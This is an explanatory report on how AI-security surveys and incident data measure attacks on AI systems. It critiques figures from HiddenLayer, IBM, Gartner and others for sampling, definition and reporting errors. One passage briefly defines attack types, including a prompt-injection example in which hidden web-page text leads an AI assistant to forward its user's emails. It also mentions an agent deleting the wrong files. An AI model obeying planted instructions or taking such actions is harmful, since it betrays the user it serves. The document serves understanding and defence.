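# Threat-landscape reports on AI security: what surveys and incident data show about how often AI systems are attacked

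## What threat-landscape reports are and what attack frequency means

A threat-landscape report is a periodic publication that describes which attacks are occurring or expected, usually by combining survey figures, incidents, research and predictions. Security companies, consultancies and public agencies publish them, and since 2024 some have covered only AI systems. Their headline figures differ widely. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of the organisations in its study had a breach of an AI model or application between March 2024 and February 2025, while HiddenLayer (2024), a company that sells security products for AI models, reported that 74% of organisations definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024. The second figure is more than five times the first, although the two periods share ten months.

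Neither figure is an attack rate, although readers often interpret them that way. This is partly because of how companies produce these reports and partly because of what "attack" and "frequency" can mean.

### How a commercial report comes about

HiddenLayer's yearly report makes a convenient specimen, because the company publishes an outline of its contents alongside a long press release.

A survey's sponsor, usually a security vendor, chooses the questions and therefore what the results can cover. HiddenLayer (2026) asked about breaches, budgets, which team controls AI security, and whether companies hire outside partners to detect threats to AI. Some vendors also ask about buying preferences. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a summary of a 2026 survey in which 93% of security leaders preferred new security capabilities to be part of a broader platform, a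 finding that helps vendors market their platforms.

A research firm then recruits the respondents. For IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the Ponemon Institute conducts the research, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. Recruitment determines whom the percentages describe. Every organisation in IBM's sample had already suffered some kind of data breach, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), so the percentages do not describe companies in general. Answers can also vary with the respondent's job. In a survey by the technology group Thales, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI risk moves into the security budget spotlight* (2026), 78% of chief executives and other top managers reported no breach of their on-premises systems, against 58% of all respondents. Some sponsors disclose a fair amount about this stage. The release for the 2026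 *Cyberthreat Defense Report*, on Business Wire, gives the number of questions (27), the months of fieldwork and the minimum company size. HiddenLayer's 2026 release gives the number of respondents (250) and their line of work ("IT and security leaders"), but not how they were recruited.

The sponsor then chooses which findings to headline. HiddenLayer led in 2026 with the finding that one in eight reported AI breaches involved agentic systems, meaning AI that browses, runs code and uses tools with little supervision. This share would stay the same if every kind of breach doubled, so it doesn't measure how often breaches happen. The 2026 release omits the share of organisations that had a breach, which was the first finding listed in the previous edition. It does include the share that didn't know whether they had had one, which was 31%, but incorrectly describes this as "over a third".

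The sponsor's own researchers supply much of the rest. After the survey, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) covers recent changes in AI technology, the places where attackers get in, five threat areas, original research and a catalogue of real misuse. This evidence differs in kind from survey data. A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack can work, and a case study shows that something happened at least once. Publishing them alongside a survey can make a percentage look better supported than it is.

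Threat-landscape reports also offer predictions and advice. HiddenLayer's *2025 AI Threat Landscape Report* (2025) closed with a chapter of both. The 2026 edition advises leaders to adopt runtime monitoring (watching a model while it is in use) and adversarial testing (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), and suggests questions for buyers to ask vendors. Two of the four modules in HiddenLayer's own product, AI Runtime Security and AI Attack Simulation, correspond to these two practices.

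Finally, a press release publicizes the figures. HiddenLayer's lists a public-relations agency as its contact, and Business Journal Daily's *AI Security Company Releases 2026 Threat Report* reproduces whole sentences of it almost word for word. Qualifiers tend to get lost in this process, sometimes in the company's own announcement. When HiddenLayer (2024) launched its first edition, it wrote "surveyed companies" in the text but dropped "surveyed" from the headline, which stated that 77% of companies had identified breaches to their AI. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024) also left the word out, while Carrier Management (2024) kept it. Basic details are inconsistent too. The web page for the 2026 report credits "500+ security professionals", while the release gives 250. The release with the 74% figure is dated March 2024, although it covers the whole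 of that year.

### Reports built from incidents

Public agencies more often base their reports on recorded events. ENISA (2025), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used nearly 4,900 selected incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. They came from public reports, EU countries and members of an information-sharing programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency*. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the cybersecurity service of the EU's own institutions, is also based on malicious activity its analysts tracked through the year. They identified at least 174 threat actors, up from 110 in 2024. Both reports cover cyber threats in general, with AI as one subject among many.

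An incident collection avoids the weaknesses of a questionnaire because somebody has looked at each case, but it provides a count without a denominator. ENISA can work out from its 4,900 incidents which kinds were common among those it collected, but not what fraction of European organisations had one.

For a long time, even individual cases of attacks on AI systems were scarce. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a risk assessment the UK government commissioned from the accounting firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, relied on two literature reviews and a handful of interviews. Its 23 case studies mix real events with theoretical proofs of concept, and it lists the shortage of suitable real-world cases among its limitations. One of the two reviews covered government and industry reports, so official assessments can also include material from vendors.

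### What the sponsor wants and what it contributes

Both the companies that sell protection and the teams that buy it have a reason to prefer alarming figures. Sellers gain when buyers feel threatened, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says that security teams quietly use IBM's study to justify next year's budget.

Commercial interest does not explain the opening puzzle by itself, though. IBM sells AI security too, and its figure is the low one.

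Sponsors also work inside customers' systems, employ people who can take malware apart, and publish quickly, which few others can do. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes intrusions that the security company investigated itself, including some in which AI ran the exploitation with minimal human direction. HiddenLayer has added quarterly updates to its yearly report. Alongside its *AI Threat Landscape Report April-June Quarterly Update* (2026), it offers a technical companion to an account by Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, of an intrusion by AI agents in July 2026. Some casework leads to less alarming conclusions. The security company Sophos (2026) concluded from its own cases that AI lets attackers move faster through familiar operations, and that evidence of entirely new attack types remains limited. Casework is useful as early warning because a handful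 of good cases is enough to show what attackers have started to do, but measuring how often they do it also requires a count of everything the investigators were not called in to see.

### Two meanings of "AI attack"

An *attack on an AI system* is a hostile act that targets a model, its data, its application or the infrastructure that runs it. An *AI-enabled attack* is one in which the attacker uses AI, whatever the target. A criminal who clones a director's voice to trick a payments clerk has carried out an AI-enabled attack, but not an attack on an AI system. A customer who types instructions into a shop's chatbot until it reveals other people's orders has attacked an AI system without using any AI of their own. When an AI agent breaks into a chatbot, the attack is both kinds.

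The figures also include two kinds of events that involve no attacker. One is accidents, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files or a chatbot giving harmful advice. The other is shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the employer's approval, such as when an employee pastes a customer list into a public chatbot. This breaches company policy but is not itself an attack, although the data may leak and an attacker may later exploit the tool.

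IBM reports these separately. In its 2025 release, 13% of organisations had a breach of an AI model or application, one in five had a breach due to shadow AI, and attackers used AI tools in 16% of breaches. The 2026 release reports that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled and, directly underneath, that more than 20% of organisations had a breach targeting AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). These two figures are easy to confuse, but the first is a share of malicious breaches and describes the attackers' tools, while the second is a share of organisations and describes the target.

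Other surveys combine attacks on AI systems with other AI-related risks. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) reports that when the consultancy PwC asked business and technology leaders about "AI-enabled attacks", the three they most often placed in their top five were AI-directed botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning. Adversarial attacks and data poisoning are attacks on AI systems, so only the botnets fit that label. Help Net Security's *Companies built AI into core systems* (2026) covers a Check Point cloud survey, which found that more than half of companies had experienced an "AI-related security incident". The most common incidents were shadow AI, AI-generated phishing and deepfakes, and leaks of sensitive data through AI services, so a company could be counted even if none of its own AI systems had ever been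 attacked.

### The main kinds of attack on AI systems

Four kinds recur throughout the literature.

- **Prompt injection** places instructions in text that a model will read. A web page might contain hidden words telling an AI assistant to forward its user's emails, and the assistant, asked only to summarise the page, obeys.
- **Data poisoning** slips misleading records into the data from which a model learns. A spammer could flood a mail filter's training data with junk labelled as legitimate, so that the filter learns to let it through.
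- **Model theft** copies a model without permission. The thief may take the file itself, or may send a paid service many thousands of questions and train an imitation on the answers.
- **Malicious model files** carry malware inside a downloadable model. A developer fetches a free model from a public repository, and opening the file runs the attacker's code.

Many successful attacks exploit weaknesses in the ordinary software around the AI rather than using any of these. In IBM's 2026 study, the two most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces, and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each.

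### Attack rate and prevalence

The kinds of attack matter for counting because each has its own opportunities. Prompt injection can happen whenever a model reads outside text, while a malicious file needs a download and poisoning needs a training run. Any statement of frequency therefore has to name its *exposure*, the quantity that could have been attacked:

**attack rate = attacks during a period ÷ exposure during the same period**

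If 200 deployed chatbots are attacked 50 times in a year, the attack rate is 0.25 per chatbot per year. Surveys almost never measure this rate. They measure *prevalence*, the share of organisations with at least one incident in a period, and the two can differ widely. If 50 of 100 companies have one incident each, prevalence is 50% and the rate is 0.5 incidents per company. If one of those 50 has 950 more in the same period, the rate rises to 10 per company while prevalence stays at 50%.

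The size of the respondents has the opposite effect. In HiddenLayer's first survey, companies had on average 1,689 AI models in production, according to BetaNews. If each of the 77% that identified breaches had exactly one, there would be about one breach a year for every 2,200 models. That seems far less frequent than "77% of companies", though both figures would describe the same events. The length of the period also matters. The risk advisory firm Kroll found that 76% of businesses had a security incident involving AI applications or models, but over two years, and a longer period gives each company more time to have an incident.

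### From attempt to published incident

An *attempt* is any hostile try, whether or not it works. A *successful attack* achieves the attacker's goal. It becomes a *detected incident* when the victim notices it, a *reported incident* when the victim tells an outside body such as a regulator, and a *published incident* when an account becomes public. Most attempts never become published incidents.

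In a hypothetical example, 100 companies each run two AI assistants, and attackers make 10,000 prompt injection attempts against those 200 systems in one year.

| Stage | Number | Per system per year | Evidence that can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 50 | Telemetry (automatic records from security products) and honeypots (decoy systems), where someone has installed them |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 1 | Nothing directly; test attacks give a success rate under test conditions |
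| Detected incidents | 40 | 0.2 | Surveys, if the respondent knows and says so; vendors' casework |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 0.05 | Regulators and agencies such as ENISA |
| Published incidents | 3 | 0.015 | Incident databases, the press, case studies |

Someone with the telemetry would count 50 attacks per system, while someone with a public database would count three cases in total. Both counts would be correct for their own stage. Converting a count from one stage to another requires the ratios between stages, which are mostly unknown for real AI systems and also change. If a new law made victims report 20 incidents instead of 10, and the press kept covering the same proportion, published cases would double even though attackers had done nothing different.

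Survey answers give some idea of the losses in the lower rows. In IBM's 2025 study, 8% of organisations did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI models or applications. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, the share unsure whether they had had an AI breach was nearly four times as high. HiddenLayer also found that 45% of organisations in one edition, and 53% in the next, had kept quiet about a breach because they feared the consequences.

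The same invented year can produce very different prevalence figures. Suppose attackers targeted all 100 companies and succeeded at 60, of which 25 noticed. If a survey doesn't define "breach" and respondents truthfully count every blocked attempt, the figure will be 100%. If they count only the successful attacks they know about, it will be 25%. A researcher who searched the news would find at most three companies.

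## Industry surveys of breaches of AI systems

The real surveys behind the best-known figures are as open to interpretation as the invented one above, and their sponsors questioned very different groups of companies.

### HiddenLayer's three editions

For its first survey, released on 6 March 2024, HiddenLayer questioned 150 IT security and data science leaders. It reported that 77% of their companies had identified breaches to their AI in the past year. Only 14% of IT leaders said that their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks on AI models. The release does not define a breach, give the wording of the questions or explain how the respondents were recruited. On the download page for its *AI Threat landscape Report 2024* (2024), HiddenLayer states that 77% of companies "have already faced AI breaches", omitting the one-year period.

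*One Third of U.S. Companies Polled Experienced an AI Security Incident* (Seals, 2024) reports a much lower figure from another vendor that spring. HackerOne, which organises outside hackers to test its clients' systems, polled IT and security professionals, and one third said their organisation had experienced an AI-related security incident in the last year. If the two companies had sampled the same kind of business, HackerOne's figure should have been higher, because "AI-related security incident" is, if anything, a wider category than a breach of a company's own AI.

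For its second edition, which covers 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) surveyed 250 IT leaders, of whom 74% reported "definitely knowing they had an AI breach". HiddenLayer gave the previous year's figure as 67%, but its release for the first edition had put it at 77%. It presented the new result under the heading "An Increase in AI Attacks", although 74% is a fall of three points if the earlier figure was 77%.

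Question wording could explain the mismatch. Pearcy (2025), in *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025*, a post on HiddenLayer's website, added that 98% of respondents believed they had likely experienced a breach, so the questionnaire seems to have offered degrees of certainty. If the first questionnaire did too, 67% might be the respondents who were certain, and 77% might also include some who were fairly sure. But then the figure to compare with 77% would be 98%, a rise of 21 points, and it would be strange for a company announcing a rise in AI breaches to leave that out of its release.

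The phrase "definitely knowing" could also mean that respondents knew whether they had had a breach, in which case the 74% would include people who were certain they had not. The next edition gives this reading some support, because 31% of its respondents did not know whether they had had a breach, which is close to the remaining 26% in this edition. However, Pearcy wrote that 74% "definitely experienced" one. HiddenLayer's release does not include the exact question, which would settle the matter.

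If the 74% means what it appears to mean, surprisingly many respondents were certain of a breach, given how few had the means to detect one in an AI system. According to Pearcy, only 32% used a technology solution to monitor or defend their AI, and 16% had red-teamed their models (attacked them as a test). Even if all 80 companies with such technology were among the 185 that were sure of a breach, the other 105, or 42% of the sample, had no technology dedicated to finding one. They may have found out in other ways, such as a customer's complaint that a chatbot revealed someone's data, a supplier's warning, or ordinary security software catching malware that arrived inside a model. But the result is also what one would expect if many respondents used the word "breach" loosely.

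The details about these breaches raise similar doubts. HiddenLayer attributed 45% of them to malware in models from public repositories, 33% to chatbots and 21% to third-party applications. These add up to 99%, so each respondent probably chose one source, and 45% of 185 is 83 companies. A third of the sample would then have traced a breach to an infected model download in one year, although only 49% scanned such models before using them. This is hard to reconcile with the shortage of real cases that the UK government's risk assessment noted in 2024. Secrecy can explain part of the gap, since 45% of organisations said they had kept quiet about a breach. But even if all of them were among the 185, that would leave about 70 companies that had a breach and did not say they had kept it quiet.

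Respondents also told HiddenLayer where the attacks came from: North America (51%), Europe (34%), Asia (32%), South America (21%) and Africa (17%). Tracing an attack to a continent is difficult even for specialists, because attackers route their traffic through other people's machines. Some of these answers were probably impressions rather than the results of an investigation.

### The missing figure in the 2026 edition

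HiddenLayer again surveyed 250 people for its third edition, but neither the release nor the landing page gives the share that had a breach. Public figures are therefore available only for the first two editions, at 77% and 74%. In the third, 31% did not know whether they had had a breach, which shows only that at most 69% can have said yes. HiddenLayer sends the full report to readers who request it, but its public pages don't give the questions or the recruitment method for any of the three editions.

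The headline finding, that one in eight reported AI breaches involved agents, is hard to interpret without the number of companies that reported a breach. If 31% of the 250 respondents did not know whether they had a breach, at most about 172 can have reported one. If all of them did, and each counted once, one in eight is about 21 companies. It is about 16 if half the sample reported a breach, and 4 if the share was as low as the 13% in IBM's 2025 study. The finding is evidence that some companies attribute breaches to agents, but it is weak evidence of what share of breaches involve them.

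HiddenLayer's figures for shadow AI do not match from one release to the next. In the 2026 release, 76% of organisations considered it a definite or probable problem, "up from 61% in 2025", and HiddenLayer called this one of the largest shifts in its data. But the 61% figure appears in the March 2024 release. In the 2025 edition, 72% of IT leaders flagged shadow AI as a major risk. The increase is therefore either 15 points over two years or 4 points over one. HiddenLayer may have recalculated the 2025 figure to match the new answer options, but that would be odd, because "definite or probable problem" sounds like a lower bar than "major risk" and should therefore produce a percentage higher than 72%.

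The "500+ security professionals" on HiddenLayer's landing page may include the 250 respondents to the previous edition, but the company does not explain the figure there. If 500 people did answer the 2026 questionnaire, the maximum number of companies behind "one in eight" doubles to about 43.

### IBM and the Ponemon Institute

IBM documents its study far better. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the Ponemon Institute conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries or regions. The interviewees included security staff, chief executives and heads of finance who knew about the breach at first hand. Ponemon recruits a new set of organisations every year and matches it to earlier ones by industry, head count, location and size of breach. The study leaves out very small and very large breaches, and those in the 2025 report ranged from 2,960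 to 113,620 compromised records.

IBM also publishes a list of limitations, which includes "nonstatistical results". Ponemon chose the organisations by recruitment and matching, not at random, so nobody can calculate a standard margin of error for applying the results to all breached organisations. The report also contains inconsistencies. In one place, 63% of organisations lack an AI governance policy or are still developing one, while in another, 87% have no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk.

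In the study announced in IBM's press release *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), about 78 organisations (13%) reported a security incident on an AI model or application that resulted in a breach. About 48 others were unsure. IBM described the affected group as a small part of the organisations studied.

IBM defines a data breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk, even if nobody takes them. This probably explains why only 60% of the AI incidents led to compromised data, although all of them supposedly resulted in a breach. The printed question on shadow AI was whether the organisation had experienced "a security incident involving shadow AI", and 20% said yes while 11% were unsure. In its summary, however, IBM wrote that 20% had suffered a breach because of such incidents.

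The 78 organisations could name several kinds of incident:

- **Supply chain compromise** (30%) came through compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces.
- **Model inversion** (24%) uses a model's answers to reconstruct the private data from which it learned.
- **Model evasion** (21%) manipulates an input so that the model misjudges it, as when malware slips past an AI filter.
- **Prompt injection** accounted for 17% and **data poisoning** for 15%.

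These percentages represent only about 13 organisations that reported prompt injection and about 12 that reported data poisoning. One organisation changing its answer would move either figure by more than a percentage point, so the figures are a weak basis for ranking attack types.

### A share of breached organisations

Because IBM's sample contains only breached organisations, the 13% answers a narrower question than most readers suppose: among organisations that had a breach, how many had one that involved their AI? To get from there to organisations in general, one has to multiply:

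**share of all organisations with an AI breach = share with any data breach × share of those whose breach involved AI**

IBM does not measure how many organisations have a data breach in a year, so that figure has to be assumed or taken from another source. If 10% do, and 13% of those have an AI breach, then 1.3% of all organisations have an AI breach. The result is 2.6% if 20% have a data breach, and 5.2% if 40% do. Surveys give some idea of which assumption is realistic. In the 2025 Thales survey, 14% of organisations reported a breach in the past 12 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mounting GenAI Cyber Risks Spur Investment in AI Security*. That would imply an AI breach at about 1.8% of organisations.

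The calculation covers only mid-sized data breaches involving AI. A company whose chatbot followed an attacker's instructions but exposed no confidential records was not eligible for IBM's study, and neither was one that lost 500 records or 5 million. The prevalence of attacks of all kinds on AI systems must therefore be higher. The estimate also assumes that the organisations IBM recruited resemble other breached organisations.

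IBM's restriction of its sample to breach victims makes the difference between the headline figures harder to explain. The restriction should raise the share with an AI breach, yet IBM's figure is lower than HiddenLayer's 74%. Even if 40% of organisations had a data breach every year, HiddenLayer's figure would be 14 times the share that IBM's figure implies for all organisations.

### Why "97% lacked access controls" needs a comparison

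IBM's most quoted finding from 2025, after the 13%, is that 97% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper AI access controls, meaning restrictions on who or what can use a model and its data. IBM concluded that ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached. The 97% alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, because IBM's 2025 report doesn't give the same figure for organisations without an AI breach. If 97% of those also lacked the controls, then organisations without controls were no more likely to have a breach than organisations with them.

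The 2026 edition comes closer. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reported from it that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, and that 40% of organisations overall used access controls on AI models and data. The law firm Alston & Bird put the share of organisations with an incident involving AI models or applications at 21%. If all three percentages describe the same 602 organisations, one can reconstruct the comparison:

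- About 126 organisations had an AI breach, of which 116 lacked controls and 10 had them.
- About 361 organisations in the whole sample lacked controls, so 32% of those without controls had an AI breach (116 of 361).
- About 241 had controls, so 4% of those with controls had an AI breach (10 of 241).

That difference is large and in the direction IBM suggested, but the comparison has weaknesses. The percentages may come from different questions, as "lacked proper controls" is a stricter test than "used access controls at all". Hindsight probably also affects the answers, because an organisation that has just had an AI breach has good reason to think its controls were not proper, while one with identical controls and no breach may be satisfied with them. Organisations with controls probably also do other things well, which could explain some of their lower breach rate.

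### The 2026 results and the "56% increase"

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 21% had a breach targeting AI models or applications, up from 13% of the 600 organisations in the previous year's edition. If 10%, 20% or 40% of all organisations had a data breach, as assumed earlier, then 2.1%, 4.2% or 8.4% of all organisations had a breach targeting AI. The two editions cover different organisations, so part of the rise may be due to chance, which the next section tests. Part may also be due to a larger share of the surveyed organisations running AI systems, which would make AI breaches more common even if each system was as safe as before.

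IBM's headline finding in its 2026 release was that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, which it described as a 56% increase over the previous year. The increase evidently comes from comparing 25% with the previous year's 16% (25 ÷ 16 = 1.56). But the two percentages appear to have different bases, because IBM described the 16% as a share of all the breaches it studied in 2025, and only 51% of those were malicious. Human error and IT failure caused the rest.

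A breach in which an attacker used AI is malicious by definition. So if 16% of all breaches involved such an attacker and 51% were malicious, attackers used AI in 16 of every 51 malicious breaches, or 31%. The share of malicious breaches in which attackers used AI would then have fallen from 31% to 25% between the two years.

In both years, IBM may have put the question only to organisations with a malicious breach, and labelled the 2025 result too broadly. The increase from 16% to 25% would then be correct. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* describes the 2026 figure as a share of organisations that experienced a malicious attack, but this does not establish the base for 2025. IBM's 2025 report consistently refers to a share of breaches, without "malicious", so the comparison is invalid on the published wording.

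Even if the bases match, a rise of nine percentage points in a share can't show whether attacks became more frequent, and neither can HiddenLayer's one in eight. The share would also rise if the number of AI-enabled breaches stayed constant and other malicious breaches became rarer. However, the web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) presents the 56% as an "increase in AI-driven attacks".

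### Gartner and Palo Alto Networks

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, and Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, asked in their surveys about attacks, whether or not they succeeded. Their figures should therefore be higher than those for breaches, other things being equal.

Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia/Pacific between March and May 2025. It found that 32% said their organisations had experienced an attack on AI applications through the application's prompt in the last 12 months, and 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications. Some organisations presumably had both, so the share that had at least one is between 32%, if the smaller group falls entirely within the larger, and 61%, if the groups do not overlap.

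Gartner reported deepfake attacks separately, at 62%. A combined figure would have misled readers, since the deepfake share is about twice as high as either of the others. Gartner titled the release "GenAI Attacks Are on the Rise", but the text contains no figure from an earlier year to show an increase. Gartner recommended strengthening core controls and adding targeted measures for each new risk, and warned against sweeping changes.

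Palo Alto Networks reported the highest figure. Its December 2025 report found that 99% of organisations had experienced at least one attack on an AI system in the past year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The finding was based on a survey of 2,800 corporate executives and cybersecurity practitioners. A sample that large reduces random error, but it can't correct a question that almost everyone answers with yes.

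The meaning of the 99% depends on what respondents counted as an attack. Palo Alto Networks argued in the report that the attack surface of AI is still grounded in cloud infrastructure, and that securing the cloud could prevent many of the attacks. If any hostile probe of a cloud server running an AI model counts, 99% is unsurprising, because automated scans reach practically every server on the internet. The figure would then reflect routine scanning more than attackers' interest in AI. A share this close to 100% also can't show much growth in attacks, since it could rise by only one point even if attacks increased tenfold.

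### The surveys side by side

| Sponsor and edition | Sample | Eligible respondents | Event in the question | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 2024 | 150 people | IT security and data science leaders | Company identified breaches to its AI, past year | 77% |
| HiddenLayer, 2025 | 250 people | IT leaders responsible for securing or developing AI | "Definitely" had an AI breach in 2024 | 74% |
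| HiddenLayer, 2026 | 250 people | IT and security leaders | AI security breach, past 12 months | "Yes" share not in the release; 31% don't know |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations | Organisations with a mid-sized data breach | Incident on an AI model or application that resulted in a breach | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations | Organisations with a mid-sized data breach | Breach targeting AI models or applications | 21% |
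| Gartner, 2025 | 302 people | Cybersecurity leaders in three world regions | Attack through an AI application's prompt, last 12 months | 32% |
| Gartner, 2025 | Same 302 people | Same | Attack on generative AI application infrastructure, last 12 months | 29% |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2025, via Cybersecurity Dive | 2,800 people | Executives and cybersecurity practitioners | At least one attack on an AI system, past year | 99% |

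Gartner's and HiddenLayer's results are less contradictory than they look. Of the 185 companies in HiddenLayer's 2025 edition that reported a breach, a third traced it to a chatbot. Those companies are about 24% of all respondents, which is below Gartner's 32% for attacks through the prompt, as expected if some attacks fail. Most of the gap between HiddenLayer's higher overall figure and Gartner's comes from malware in downloaded models, which 33% of HiddenLayer's respondents reported. Gartner's release has no equivalent figure.

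The gap between HiddenLayer and IBM is harder to explain, though different eligibility criteria account for some of it. Pearcy described HiddenLayer's respondents as people responsible for securing or developing AI, so all of them worked for companies with AI to attack. IBM's organisations only needed to have had a data breach, and some may have had little or no AI. Even if half of IBM's sample ran no AI, the share among the other half would be 26%, only about a third of HiddenLayer's 74%.

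The rest of the difference probably comes from what counted as a breach. In IBM's study, a breach had to put thousands of confidential records at risk, and several people at each organisation described it to an interviewer. A respondent to HiddenLayer's questionnaire may have counted an infected file that never ran, or a chatbot that a customer persuaded to swear, but we can't tell without the wording of the question. HiddenLayer's 74% is evidence that people who work on AI security widely believe their companies have had some kind of AI incident. IBM's figures support the more specific claim that AI systems were involved in a minority of mid-sized data breaches, and that this share was larger in the second year.

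### Figures that changed in retelling

Journalists and companies have changed several of these results when repeating them. For example, Carrier Management reported that HiddenLayer's first survey covered 50 security and data science leaders, when the actual number was 150.

In HiddenLayer's 2026 release, one in eight reported AI breaches involved agentic systems. Business Journal Daily changed the meaning by inserting the word "companies", writing that "1 in 8 companies reported AI breaches are now linked to agentic systems". The sentence is hard to parse, but readers will most likely think that an eighth of companies had a breach involving agents. That would be 31 of the 250 respondents, while the original figure allows for about 21 at most.

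IBM's 2026 release put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million overall and $6 million for AI-enabled breaches. Security Management misreported the $6 million as the global average for all data breaches and the $4.99 million as the previous year's average, which was actually $4.44 million. An overall average of $6 million is hardly possible given the other averages in the same article, which are all well below it. They are $4.56 million for breaches of data stored on an organisation's own premises, $5.38 million for public cloud and $5.39 million for data spread across several environments.

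IBM may have contributed to the confusion by using the same figure for two different things. Its report page gives $6 million as the average cost of a breach through model inversion, which is an attack on an AI system, while its press release uses the figure for attackers who use AI. Both can be true, since the two averages round to the same figure. eSecurity Planet gives $6.07 million for model inversion and "more than $6 million" for AI-driven incidents.

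Fierce Network's *IBM* (2026) reported in its text that one in four malicious breaches are AI-enabled, but its headline omitted "malicious" and applied the figure to all security breaches. If about half of breaches were malicious, as in 2025, the correct figure for all breaches would be about one in eight.

IBM's British press office wrote in *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) that AI-driven cyberattacks had "surged 56% globally" and that more than one in four organisations worldwide had reported AI-generated attacks. The first claim presents a change in a share as a change in the number of attacks. The second omits that the study covered only organisations that had already had a data breach, and that the figure applies only to those whose breach was malicious. If, for example, 20% of organisations have a data breach in a given year and half of those breaches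 are malicious, a quarter of the malicious ones would amount to 2.5% of all organisations.

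## How survey errors change a reported breach rate

Even when journalists quote a survey correctly, its percentage can be far from the share of companies that really had a breach. Most of the errors that cause the difference are simple enough to calculate.

### Chance

A survey of a few hundred companies will produce slightly different percentages each year even if nothing has changed. Statisticians express this *sampling error* as a 95% interval, a range calculated so that about 95 of 100 repeated surveys would give one containing the true value. If p is the reported share in each year and n is the number of respondents, the interval for the change between two years is:

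**(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]**

HiddenLayer reported a rise in AI breaches from 67% to 74%, based on 150 respondents in the earlier edition and 250 in the later one. The standard error of the difference is 4.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 16. Each edition would have needed about 325 respondents for the interval around a 7-point rise to exclude zero. If the earlier figure was really 77%, the interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 6.

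IBM's figures are better evidence of a change. The share of organisations reporting a breach of AI models or applications rose from 13% of 600 to 21% of 602, an increase of 8 percentage points with an interval of about 4 to 12. If both groups were random samples, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But they weren't, so the interval shows only the minimum uncertainty for surveys of this size. Part of the rise may come from differences between the organisations that the Ponemon Institute recruited in the two years.

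The interval widens quickly when a percentage describes only part of the sample. IBM's 17% for prompt injection is a share of about 78 organisations, so its interval runs from roughly 9% to 25%. HiddenLayer's 2026 survey found that 35% of respondents attributed AI breaches to malware in public repositories, down from 45% in the previous edition. At most about 172 companies can have reported a breach in 2026, and about 185 did a year earlier. With samples of that size, the fall is 10 points plus or minus 10, so chance could just about explain it.

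### Who joins and who answers

Selection error arises when the companies that answer a survey differ from those that don't. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), a critique by two Microsoft researchers, show what happens when victims and non-victims respond at different rates. If victims are k times as likely to respond:

**reported share = (k × true share) ÷ (k × true share + 1 − true share)**

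Suppose half of all victims respond but only a tenth of non-victims do, so k is 5. A true share of 2% would then be reported as 9%, and a true share of 36% as 74%. Florêncio and Herley suspected this bias in a 2007 Gartner survey on phishing, whose estimate of the share of victims was ten times as high as estimates from other methods.

The formula doesn't include the number of respondents, so inviting ten times as many companies in the same way would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

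An IT leader who has just dealt with an AI incident may well be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI security. However, victims would have to be 19 times as likely as non-victims to respond for a true share of 13% to become 74%, so this bias is unlikely to account for the whole gap between IBM and HiddenLayer. The bias can also lower the reported share. If embarrassment makes victims half as likely as non-victims to respond, a true share of 20% becomes 11%. IBM didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that responded. It believes its sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes, which may have fewer AI breaches but may also notice more of them.

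A different problem affects surveys that recruit from an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who volunteered to answer surveys, usually for a reward. According to Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, the rewards encourage people to complete as many surveys as possible, and many make no effort to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured the problem for Pew by asking 11,114 American adults about things that almost certainly never happened to them:

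- 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.
- 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920.
- 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built.
- 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up.

Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of the four. With so many respondents, the 95% interval for the space station figure is only 9.4% to 10.6%, even though the true value is practically zero.

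These false answers don't cancel out, because careless respondents tend to say yes. The survey firm SSRS calls this a "positivity bias" in *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, and says it can overstate rare behaviours by orders of magnitude. In one opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center (2024) put the same question to a *probability sample*, in which every member of a listed population has a known chance of selection, only 3% agreed.

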